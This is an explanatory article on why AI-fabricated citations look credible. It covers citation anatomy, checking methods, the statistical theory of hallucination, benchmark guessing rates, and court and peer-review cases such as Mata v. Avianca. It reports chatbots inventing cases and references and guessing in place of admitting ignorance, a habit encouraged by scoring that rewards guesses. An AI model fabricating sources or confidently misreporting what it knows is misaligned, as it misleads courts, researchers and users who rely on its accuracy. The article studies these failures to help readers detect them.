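# Why fabricated citations look credible: fluency, formatting and other surface cues

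## What a citation promises and how a language model imitates one

A citation is a short description of a source, written in a standard format so that readers can find and read it. Courts and journals depend on citations because judges cannot rehear every earlier case and scientists cannot repeat every earlier experiment. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write citations. Some of these are fabricated, which means that the source they cite, such as a court case or journal article, does not exist. Lawyers have filed fabricated citations in court, most famously in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) that well over 100,000 entered the scientific literature in 2025.

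Most of them look perfectly ordinary.

### The parts of a citation

US lawyers cite one federal appeals decision as *Vela v. City of Houston*, 276 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001). Vela and the City of Houston are the parties to the dispute, and people use their names to discuss the case and search for it. "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints decisions of the federal courts of appeals. This decision begins on page 659 of volume 276. A librarian could find it from the volume, reporter and page without knowing the names.

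The brackets name the court, here the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, and give the year. A reader needs to know the court to judge how much the decision counts, since it binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. The year shows how much time later courts have had to overrule it. A lawyer who quotes a passage adds a second page number, called a pincite, after the first. In "678 F.Supp.3d 443, 461", the case starts on page 443 and the quoted words are on page 461.

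A journal reference does the same job with different fields. One example is a 2024 article by S. Farquhar, J. Kossen, L. Kuhn and Y. Gal. The authors' names give credit and let a specialist see whose work it is. The title, "Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy", gives the subject and is the easiest thing to search for. The journal name, *Nature*, shows whose editors and reviewers approved the article, and volume 630, pages 625–630, gives its place in print. The DOI, or digital object identifier, 10.1038/s41586-024-07421-0, is a permanent code that the publisher registers for the article. Entering it on the DOI system's website opens the article's page. The part before the slash identifies the publisher. The part after it is the publisher's own label, which for recent research articles in *Nature* starts with "s41586" and digits for the year, so anyone who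 has seen a few could make up another.

Much of this is redundant, since either the title or the DOI is usually enough to find the article. A suspicious reader can use that redundancy to check a citation, because all the fields in a genuine one lead to the same source.

### Four checks

The easiest way for a reader to check a citation is to look at its format, such as whether the reporter's abbreviation is real, whether the volume comes before the page, and whether the DOI starts with "10." This takes seconds and requires no database, but it catches very little beyond the mistakes of people who don't know the conventions. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, mention a court brief that placed the Vela case at 216 F.3d 659. The correct volume is 276, but both versions are equally well formed.

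An existence check takes a little longer because the reader has to look up whether any source exists at the cited place or under the cited title. This check exposes wholly invented cases and articles, but it can err both ways. When Zhao and colleagues ran references from 2.5 million papers against two large scholarly indexes, the first automatic pass matched 95.1% of them. Many of the unmatched references were real, and typically the source was non-academic or the software had misread the title. A newer problem is that the check can also pass a source that doesn't exist. Google Scholar now lists a growing number of works that nobody can trace to a real publication and that appear only because other papers have cited them. A search engine entry alone is therefore weak proof, and a careful reader will want to see the document itself or the publisher's page for it.

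The next step is the match check, which confirms that the names, title, date, venue and identifier all belong to the same source. It catches the wrong Vela volume and a real address with another case's name attached. A mismatch does not prove that a machine invented anything. Liu and colleagues built their test material from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and their checking software found more than ten errors that the human authors had missed.

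The support check takes the most effort, because the reader has to open the source and read it to see whether it says what the writer cites it for. No easier check will catch a misattributed citation, which leads to a real source that does not say what the writer claims or does not contain the words quoted. The reader also needs access to the source, and many US court opinions are behind the paywalls of commercial databases.

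Liu and colleagues' results give some idea of how the difficulty rises. They planted five kinds of error in excerpts from legal briefs and had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, search legal databases and the web for them. It caught every non-existent citation and 97.1% of the cases where the name and the address did not match. For real cases that did not support the stated point the figure was 84.0%, for misquotations 82.6%, and for wrong pincites 18.2%. The last number is so low mainly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers. (These figures count planted errors caught. They leave out any sound citations that the model flagged by mistake.)

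### Why the form comes without the source

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust a language model until it predicts a very large body of text well. That text is full of citations, and the four collections that Zhao and colleagues audited hold 111 million references between them. These references follow a handful of patterns, so the model gets a lot of practice at writing a volume number, then a reporter, then a page. It gets far less practice at any particular citation. An obscure article may turn up only a few times in the whole body of text, and no rule of grammar or style lets the model work out the article's page numbers from its title.

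For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without searching the web, the chatbots gave three titles with three different years, all believable but wrong.

Their explanation starts from a simpler task, sorting plausible statements into valid and invalid ones. A model that cannot do the sorting will also generate invalid statements, and they prove a lower bound on how many:

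error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements, and E is the set of plausible but false ones. The term δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities fit the real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. Models rarely misspell words because spelling has learnable patterns, which make valid statements easy to tell from false ones. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern a model could learn, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one.

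For arbitrary facts of this kind, a freshly pretrained model's error rate should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data, leaving aside some small correction terms. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of what you have seen so far appeared only once, roughly a fifth of what comes next will be new to you.

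The theorem only partly covers citations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which contains an earlier version of the theorem, point out that publications tend to appear many times, on CVs, in indexes and on university pages, so statistics alone does not force a model to invent them. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model has to store a great deal besides article titles.

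The best evidence on this point fits the capacity explanation rather well. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, with no search tool, for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics, then checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were right in every field, 68 matched a real paper but contained errors, and 17 matched no real paper. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75). The turning point came at around 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced the record almost word for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts, while journal names and page numbers needed far more repetition. So a few appearances in the training data are evidently not enough. The thresholds are rough because they come from one model and one discipline, and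 Niimi's earlier analysis of the same kind of data put them nearer 100 and 1,000.

One of the 17 fabricated citations credits "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data" to J. Kossen and three others, in a real engineering journal. A J. Kossen is also the second author of the *Nature* article above. Niimi's instructions let the model leave a field blank if it was unsure, but they required five papers per topic and allowed no further explanation. Niimi (2025) concedes in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* that this effectively ruled out answering "I don't know".

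Grading may also encourage models to guess. After pretraining, developers refine a model and compare it with rivals on standard tests. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If each wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% likely to be right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. Both arguments concern incentives and do not establish how many fabricated citations those incentives cause. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which refinement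 reduced some kinds of falsehood.

Current models differ widely in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures this with a test of factual recall called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), except for the last two rows, which come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

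| Model | Developer | Wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies only to the other 42%, and it gave a wrong answer to fewer than 5% of all questions. The test also covers general facts, so the 59% figure does not estimate how many of a model's citations are fabricated. It does show that a strong model can still guess instead of declining to answer, and that a new release does not always guess less, since OpenAI's newest model guesses more than the one before it.

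### What retrieval changes

Many chatbots now use retrieval, in which software searches for documents and gives the model their text before it answers. In principle, this is a large improvement for citations, because the model can copy the title, authors and DOI from the page instead of reconstructing them from training. Kalai and Vempala recommended a similar approach, consulting a database of facts while the model writes.

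Searching only helps if it finds the right thing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about "MCP", where a model should search for "Model Context Protocol" but may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead. If the search finds nothing, the model still has an incentive to guess. A search can also return one of the phantom entries in Google Scholar. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references were still increasing in 2025, after search tools had spread. They suspect that AI research assistants contributed to this, though their evidence is mostly timing.

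Retrieval also does not check whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. Kalai and Vempala note that models asked to summarise a document sometimes add facts that are not in it, even when told to use nothing else. A citation copied from a real page will pass the checks for format, existence and match, but the page may not make the claim attributed to it.

### What correct form is worth as evidence

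How much a well-formed citation should reassure a reader depends on its diagnosticity, which is how much more often genuine citations have correct form than fabricated ones do. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 citations are fabricated, and that 95% of the genuine citations and 20% of the fakes have the correct form. Then 9,405 genuine citations and 20 fakes look right, so a reader who picks one of these at random has about a 0.2% chance of picking a fake, down from 1% among all the citations. A malformed citation is more likely to be fake, since 80 of the 575 malformed ones are, or about 14%.

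If the fakes also have correct form 95% of the time, then 9,405 genuine citations and 95 fakes look right. The chance that a correctly formatted citation is fake is therefore 95 in 9,500, or 1%, the same as before the reader checked its form. The malformed citations include 495 genuine ones and 5 fakes, which is also 1%, so checking the form doesn't help the reader identify fakes.

For a long time, a well-formed citation was probably a good sign that the source existed. Inventing a convincing legal citation took work, because the forger had to know the law reporters, pick a volume that fitted the year, and get the abbreviations right. Most people who could do that had the source at hand, and copying from it was easier. Liu and colleagues describe invented legal citations as exceedingly rare before generative AI. A language model can get the form right just as easily when no source exists,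 so readers who trust tidy citations, as they once had good reason to, can now be misled.

Looking up the source still separates genuine citations from fakes, but a failed lookup is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 1% of 10,000 citations are fake, and a database finds 95% of the genuine ones and 2% of the fakes. It will fail to find 593 citations, of which 98 are fake. A failed lookup therefore raises the chance of fabrication from 1% to about 17%, which is ample reason to search elsewhere but a poor basis for accusing the author.

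## Invented court cases that look real

The best-known fabricated citations came to light when opposing lawyers tried to look them up. In March 2023, lawyers for the airline Avianca told a federal court in New York that they could not find seven decisions cited by Roberto Mata, a passenger who had sued after a metal serving cart hit his knee. They put the names of the missing cases in quotation marks but did not explicitly say that the cases were fabricated.

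Avianca argued that Mata had sued too late because the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyers needed cases in which a bankruptcy had suspended that limit. One of them, Steven Schwartz, did the research. He normally practised in state courts, his firm's database gave him limited access to federal decisions, and he thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine. He asked it to argue the point, then to supply federal cases, and then to supply more. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

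### *Varghese*, part by part

The lead case in the argument was an invented one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). Nothing in the citation looks out of place. China Southern is a real airline, and the Eleventh Circuit is a real appeals court whose decisions appear in F.3d. Volume 925 does contain decisions from 2019.

The citation's details do not match the records. Page 1339 of that volume falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins on page 1291 and comes from a different court, the D.C. Circuit. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk found no party called Varghese in the court's electronic files, which go back to 2010. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) identifies a 2008 New York case called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, but that case has nothing to do with airlines, and the similar name may be a coincidence.

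Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions, and they filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* excerpt had a docket number (the court's file number for a case), 18-13694, which starts with a plausible year of filing but belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The excerpt also listed a panel of three judges, with Adalberto Jordan as the author. Jordan and Robin Rosenbaum do sit on the Eleventh Circuit. The third, Patrick Higginbotham, is a senior judge of the Fifth Circuit, but judges sometimes visit other circuits, so a lawyer who noticed might not have been suspicious.

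The opinion's prose was much worse than its heading. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". The plaintiff is at first Susan Varghese, who sues over the death of George Scaria Varghese, and then Anish Varghese, who lost his seat on an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for Chapter 7 bankruptcy as a tactical response to losing in the trial court, but the filing later becomes a Chapter 13, which is a different procedure. The airline also goes bankrupt, in China. Arbitration comes up abruptly, quotation marks are left unclosed, and the text stops before reaching a conclusion.

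Both of Mata's lawyers had this excerpt before it went to the court. Peter LoDuca, who signed the filings, had read the original brief for "a flow" and for large grammatical errors, and he testified that it never crossed his mind that the cases were bogus. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without finding it. He told the court he had thought the missing cases might be unpublished or hard to get, and said they had "various indicia of reliability", such as captions, judges from the correct locations and analysis that sounded authentic. Castel disbelieved parts of this account, so it is weak evidence of what Schwartz thought at the time. His list of what the fakes got right is fairly accurate, except for the analysis.

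### Why an invented page lands in a real book

The *Varghese* excerpt cites other cases, several of them also invented. Castel described what the law reports actually contain at the citations given for six of these cases, for *Varghese* itself, and for two more decisions that ChatGPT had written.

| Invented citation | Real case on that page | Its first page | Its court and year |
|---|---|---|---|
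| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019) | *J.D. v. Azar* | 1291 | D.C. Cir. 2019 |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 (11th Cir. 1984) | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* | 1153 | 11th Cir. 1984 |
| *Gen. Wire Spring Co. v. O'Neal Steel*, 556 F.2d 713 (5th Cir. 1977) | *United States v. Clerkley* | 709 | 4th Cir. 1977 |
| *Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines*, 92 F.3d 1074 (11th Cir. 1996) | Two brief orders in other cases | 1074 | 11th Cir. |
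| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean*, 772 F.3d 1278 (11th Cir. 2014) | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life* | 1269 | 11th Cir. 2014 |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008) | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* | 1235 | 11th Cir. 2008 |
| *In re BDC 56 LLC*, 330 B.R. 466 (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | *In re 652 West 160th LLC* | 455 | Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005 |
| *Miller v. United Airlines*, 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999) | *Greenleaf v. Garlock* | 352 | 3d Cir. 1999 |
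| *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* | 121 | D.D.C. 2012 |

All nine addresses lead to something real. Publishers number the volumes of law reports in sequence and print the decisions one after another. The third series of the Federal Reporter has 999 volumes, most of them well over a thousand pages long, so almost any volume number up to 999, followed by a page number in the hundreds, leads to a decision.

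The year is not much harder to get right, because volume numbers rise over time. Among the real decisions in the table, volume 174 dates from 1999, volume 516 from 2008, volume 772 from 2014 and volume 925 from 2019. A model trained on millions of citations can learn that pattern. Wherever the judge gave the year of the real decision, the fake citation has the same year.

A model has more trouble with the court, since each volume mixes decisions from all over the country. In four of the nine, the real decision came from a different court. Five matches out of nine is still better than blind guessing would do, and *Holliday*, *Hyatt* and *Petersen* each have the exact address of a real ruling by the court they name. The model had probably memorised some genuine addresses and attached new names to them. Two of the volume numbers look borrowed as well. The Supreme Court did decide a *Zicherman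 v. Korean Air Lines*, at 516 U.S. 217, and the fake one is in volume 516 of a different series. The real *In re BDC 56* is at 330 F.3d 111 and the fake at 330 B.R. 466. (Nine citations from one 2023 chatbot can't settle how often this happens.)

A real decision at the cited page can mislead anyone who checks only the address, and it has also misled software. UNC Law Library says that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of US law, at first included the *Varghese* text that the judge had attached to his opinion as an example, and added live links to the citations inside it. Within days they replaced the text with an image. Both have since occasionally linked the name of a fake case to the real case at the same address. Checking whether the name and address match catches this error. Looking at the page numbers also helps, because six of the nine fakes start partway through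 another case, including *Varghese*, which starts 48 pages in.

### Fakes with local detail

Many decisions never appear in a printed volume, so lawyers cite them by docket number and Westlaw serial number. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona considered a brief in a dispute over disability benefits. Among other cases, the brief cited *Hobbs v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* as a decision of the same court, dated 21 July 2021, with the docket number CV-20-00613-PHX-MTL and the Westlaw number 2021 WL 3082823.

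A local lawyer would recognise most of that. "CV-20" marks a civil case from 2020, PHX is Phoenix, and MTL are the initials of Michael T. Liburdi, a judge of the court. That case does not exist, and neither do two others in the brief, *Brown v. Colvin* and *Wofford v. Berryhill*, whose citations had the initials of Liburdi's colleagues John Z. Boyle and Douglas L. Rayes. People who appeal against the Social Security Administration usually name its head as the defendant, and Colvin and Berryhill fit the dates on those two citations, 2016 and 2018.

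The invented cases were mixed in with real ones. Magistrate Judge Alison Bachus checked all 19 citations in the brief. Sixteen lead to genuine cases, though several of those do not contain the quoted words or support the point. By her count, five to seven of the 19 held up. Cronkite News, an Arizona news service, used the higher figure and reported that 12 of the 19 were "fabricated, misleading, or unsupported".

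Several lawyers handled this brief before the court itself discovered the fake cases. A contract attorney wrote it after the firm had sent her a court's warning about AI and non-existent cases. A supervising attorney called the arguments "great", and the lawyer who signed the brief said she had reviewed it. The government's lawyers answered it without questioning whether any of the cases existed, and the one citation they criticised was genuine. The signing lawyer never confirmed that anyone had used AI, although an exhibit to her response described the three cases as "likely fabricated by artificial intelligence".

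### A case number that was too high

English courts number their own judgments, so a citation to one can omit the volume and page. For example, "[2024] EWCA Crim 12" would refer to the twelfth judgment of 2024 from the Criminal Division of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales.

On 29 October 2026 the High Court ruled on a challenge to the prosecution of a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11. In her recorded reasons for continuing the prosecution, a senior prosecutor had relied three times on *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). No such decision exists. The name is hard to search for because English courts use initials to protect children and others, so names like this recur.

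The number 3529 in the invented citation also looks too high. By 25 August 2026, the Court of Appeal (Criminal Division) had reached only 1021 for the year, the number on its judgment in *R v. AGC (Reporting Restriction decision)* (2026). At that pace, it would reach about 1,600 by the end of the year. The court's output in 2024 may have been different, but it would have had to be more than twice as large for 3529 to exist. Someone who knew roughly how many judgments the court issues each year could have spotted the problem from the citation alone.

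Nobody caught the false citation for more than five months. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision within a week, in April, and the boy's lawyers discovered the problem after the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) sent them the record in October. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB* [2009] UKHL 20, which has a different year, court and number. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges found this "unsatisfactory" but let the prosecution continue, because what mattered was whether the principles in her record were good law. They did not establish where the citation came from, but *The Guardian* understood that it was from an AI answer to an internet search. The CPS had already apologised that year for invented authorities in an extradition appeal, which Solicitors Journal's *Tobosaru v Romania* (2026) covers.

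### What gave them away

The other two federal decisions that ChatGPT wrote for Mata's lawyers had faults similar to those in *Varghese*. In *Miller*, the court applies the Warsaw Convention, an older treaty on international flights, to a real 1991 crash on a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. The decision also mentions a United Airlines bankruptcy petition from December 1992, but Castel found no public record of one (United went bankrupt in 2002). *Petersen* confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as precedent.

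| Feature | What the fakes got right | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Party names | Real companies and officials, ordinary surnames | No such party in the court's files |
| Volume and page | A real volume from the right year | Another case on the page, often one that starts earlier |
| Court | A real court that the reporter covers | The decision at that address came from a different court |
| Judges | Real judges, mostly of the named court | A Fifth Circuit judge on an Eleventh Circuit panel |
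| Docket number | Correct format, plausible year | The number belongs to an unrelated case |
| English judgment number | Correct format | Far more judgments than the court issues in a year |
| Dates and events | A real airline, a real crash | A bankruptcy ten years too early |
| Reasoning | Legal vocabulary, quotations, further citations | Changing plaintiffs, no conclusion, a case that cites itself |

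The features in the middle column barely help distinguish fake citations from real ones. Bachus, borrowing a phrase from an earlier ruling, wrote that the Arizona fakes had "all the markings of a hallucinated case", and listed those markings as a realistic name, a real court, a real judge's initials and a date. Genuine citations have the same markings, so the Arizona fakes looked suspicious only after the court had searched for them and found nothing.

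Detecting almost any fault in the right-hand column takes a lookup or some reading. An expert might notice the visiting judge or the English number unaided, but the other faults are not visible in the citation. Several failures together are also much stronger evidence of fabrication than one. Bachus quoted another court's remark that one non-existent case "may be a mere mistake", whereas three in the same brief are hard to explain as a typing error or a gap in the database.

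### How often models invent cases

Court records can't show how often models invent citations, so researchers have models write legal documents and then check every citation. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. They checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of US court decisions. The early GPT-4o models were much better than GPT-3.5. Progress then stopped, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001).

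The 8,000 citations average roughly ten per document. If each had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, a document with ten would contain at least one fake about half the time. The errors are probably not independent, since a model with little information on one obscure point will have little on the next, so the fakes would be concentrated in fewer documents. Liu and colleagues also found that the newer models cite more cases per document and choose less familiar ones, so a reader has more to check and is less likely to know the cases.

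GPT-5.1 is now several releases behind OpenAI's best model, and the free version was never the strongest. But it is probably close to what people without a lawyer use, and they file many of the fakes. Stronger models seem to make different errors. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which models wrote briefs and could search CourtListener for part of the test. The strongest models still sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside, but the cases in those errors were real. That is what one would expect when a model can look cases up, though Hicks gives no rate of invented cases for the test, so it can't be compared with the 6.57%.

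### The fakes that somebody caught

Most public figures on fabricated citations in court come from an online database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). A year earlier, Cronkite News had reported 486. UNC Law Library reported 1,058 American decisions at the start of June 2026, so the American total grew by more than three a day over the summer, although some of the additions may be older rulings that Charlotin had only just learned of.

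People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers account for 587. Vaquill counted 4 entries involving American lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October.

Charlotin says his list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes rulings that deal with AI-generated falsehoods in some detail but leaves out the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. A fake gets onto the list only if an opponent or a judge notices it, the judge writes about it, and the ruling reaches Charlotin.

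Fakes can go unrecorded at each of these steps. In Arizona the opposing lawyers missed all three, and judges have occasionally put invented material into their own orders. In *Lichfield v. Kubler*, which the federal appeals court in Denver decided in July 2026, counsel corrected a brief with fabricated citations only after the judges asked about them at the hearing. Without those questions, there might be no record of the fabrication. Garner, in *Bryan Garner on the discipline of getting caught*, quotes the court's complaint that it "should not have taken questioning at argument" to get a correction. Lawyers can also try to swap a fake for a real case without admitting it, and if no judge questions the swap, Charlotin has nothing to list. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), two lawyers had filed an opening brief with several fabricated citations and quotations. The Ninth Circuit held, as Garner explains,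 that replacing an invented case without admitting that it was invented does not cure the false statement.

Even counts of detected fakes vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had counted 1,058 American cases, while UNC Law Library found 889 decisions with a warning label on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw.

The list is also a poor guide to who files fakes. Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classes 64% of his British entries as people without a lawyer and 18% as lawyers. Some entries are only suspected cases, and he warns that the figures describe his collection and do not establish who errs more often. Judges may check filings from people without lawyers more closely. One judge in his collection urges "extreme caution" with case law from people who represent themselves, and a judge who follows that advice will catch a larger share of their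 fakes than of lawyers' fakes.

The fake cases identified in court orders may be clumsier than those still undetected in the files, or they may just have been read more carefully. Garner points out that an outright invention like *Varghese* is the easy kind to catch, and *Varghese* was obviously flawed once someone read it. An invented case on a minor point, in a brief that the other side has little reason to fight over, is much more likely to go unnoticed.

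## Invented scholarly references built from real parts

Peer reviewers, the researchers who judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, can miss fabricated citations. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, published a list of 100 that reviewers had missed in 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference where three to five experts read each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by the most obvious thing wrong with each.

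| Ansari's category | Number | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66 | "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", credited to John Smith and Jane Doe in an IEEE journal | No such article, and the DOI and link are invented too |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27 | "A benchmark model for power system stability controls", credited to Mario Paolone and eight others | The nine did write a paper together in 2020, but the title, volume and pages are wrong |
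| Identifier hijacking | 4 | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", credited to Alex Wang and four others | The arXiv number belongs to a different paper |
| Placeholder hallucination | 2 | "Drivlme", a driving benchmark credited to "Firstname Lastname and Others" | Nobody filled in the template, and a note says the link is "to be updated" |
| Semantic hallucination | 1 | "Progress in mechanistic interpretability", credited to N. Nanda | Neel Nanda does work on this subject, but nothing has this title |

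Ansari defines a total fabrication as having no overlap with any real work. This is a little too strong, because the journal in the first example exists and two of Ansari's other examples name real conferences. These citations are not based on a particular real paper, whereas most of the 27 partial corruptions seem to be. They are chimeric references, which combine real parts, such as real authors and a real journal, into a publication that does not exist.

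In the mildest cases, it is debatable whether the source is missing. One of the 27 cites a real paper, "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning", but leaves out two authors, adds someone who didn't work on it, and gives the wrong conference and year. Anyone who searched for the title would find the paper.

### A link that opens the wrong paper

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, often before any journal has reviewed them. arXiv numbers papers by month and then by order of arrival. The number in the "EFL" citation starts with 2107, for July 2021, and ends with 13586. Because the numbers run in sequence, almost any number below the month's total leads to a real paper, much as almost any volume and page of the Federal Reporter leads to a real decision. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in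 *HalluCitation Matters*, found a reference whose number ended in 12345, which also leads to a real but unrelated paper by another author.

A reader who clicks such a link sees a genuine arXiv page, with a title, authors, an abstract and a PDF. This offers some reassurance, because a completely invented address would have produced an error message, but it only shows that a paper exists at that address. To find the fault, the reader has to compare the title and authors on the page with those in the reference. In the "EFL" case, the number leads to a well-known survey of prompting methods for language models, and the subject is close enough that a glance at the abstract might not reveal the mismatch. A reader who notices the different title can still explain it away, because authors sometimes rename a paper when they upload a new version.

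A fabricated citation can include a real article's DOI, even though publishers make up their own labels, which should make DOIs harder to hit by accident. For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental health, and 35 of its 176 citations were fabricated. It supplied DOIs for 33 of those, and 21 of the DOIs (64%) opened real but unrelated articles.

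Fabricated references are hardest to detect when the identifier is correct. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes a reference to Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper by Madaan and colleagues. The arXiv number is correct, but the author list is invented and the title has "with GPT-4" added to the end. The link opens a paper with nearly the expected title, so only the author list clearly shows that the reference is wrong.

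### Ansari's "100% compound" result

Ansari's main conclusion is that all 100 citations were "compound", meaning each combined two kinds of failure, and that this explains why peer review missed them. The coding procedure guaranteed that all 100 would be compound, because Ansari gave every citation both a primary and a secondary code.

The secondary codes are also weak evidence of anything unusual. The most common, on 63 citations, marks a title that sounds right for the field, which is true of most genuine titles. The next, on 29, marks a real identifier that leads elsewhere. Some of those 29 are also coded as total fabrications, although Ansari defines a total fabrication as having an invented identifier. Ansari did all the coding alone over three days, so nobody knows whether a second coder would have separated the 66 from the 27 in the same way.

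A bigger problem is that the sample contains only fakes that reviewers missed and GPTZero later caught. To show that plausible titles or working links helped these citations get past reviewers, Ansari would need to compare them with fakes that reviewers noticed, and there are none in the data.

The reviewers of the papers with "Firstname Lastname" citations probably simply did not read the reference lists closely, since nobody could have found those citations convincing. Some of the other 98 fabricated citations may have got through for the same reason, in which case their appearance made no difference. Forty-nine of the 53 papers had only one or two fabricated citations, while the worst had 13.

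Fakes of this kind also appear outside that conference. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) reports the same patterns in references taken directly from language models, including real venues paired with titles they never published, surnames from the right field in new combinations, and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones.

### Whose names end up in the fakes

Zhao and colleagues' much broader audit covers 111 million references in papers since 2020 from four archives: arXiv, bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) and PubMed Central (biomedicine).

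Zhao and colleagues don't try to decide which individual references are fabricated. Because their searches already failed to match some real references before chatbots, at a fairly steady rate until late 2022, they take that earlier rate as the normal level of failure and subtract it:

estimated fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before chatbots

As a hypothetical example, if 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be the difference, 0.4%. The actual estimates for August 2025 were 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 references for 2025.

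The subtraction removes errors that stay constant, but not errors that have grown. If researchers now cite more blog posts, or more preprints too new for the indexes, part of the rise has nothing to do with AI. Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against that. Subfields of arXiv with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same held for individual papers. The method can also undercount invented references, because the search uses only titles and counts a real title with invented authors as a match.

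The method makes it harder to study the people named in the fakes, because nobody has a list of the fakes. Zhao and colleagues instead give each unmatched reference a probability *p* of being an AI invention and a probability *q* = 1 − *p* of being an ordinary failure. Both depend on the month. They then fit this equation:

y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is a property of the reference, such as how much its author has published. α is a constant, γ and δ adjust for field and month, and ε is the remaining variation. References that match a source have *p* = *q* = 0, so β estimates how much AI-invented references differ from them.

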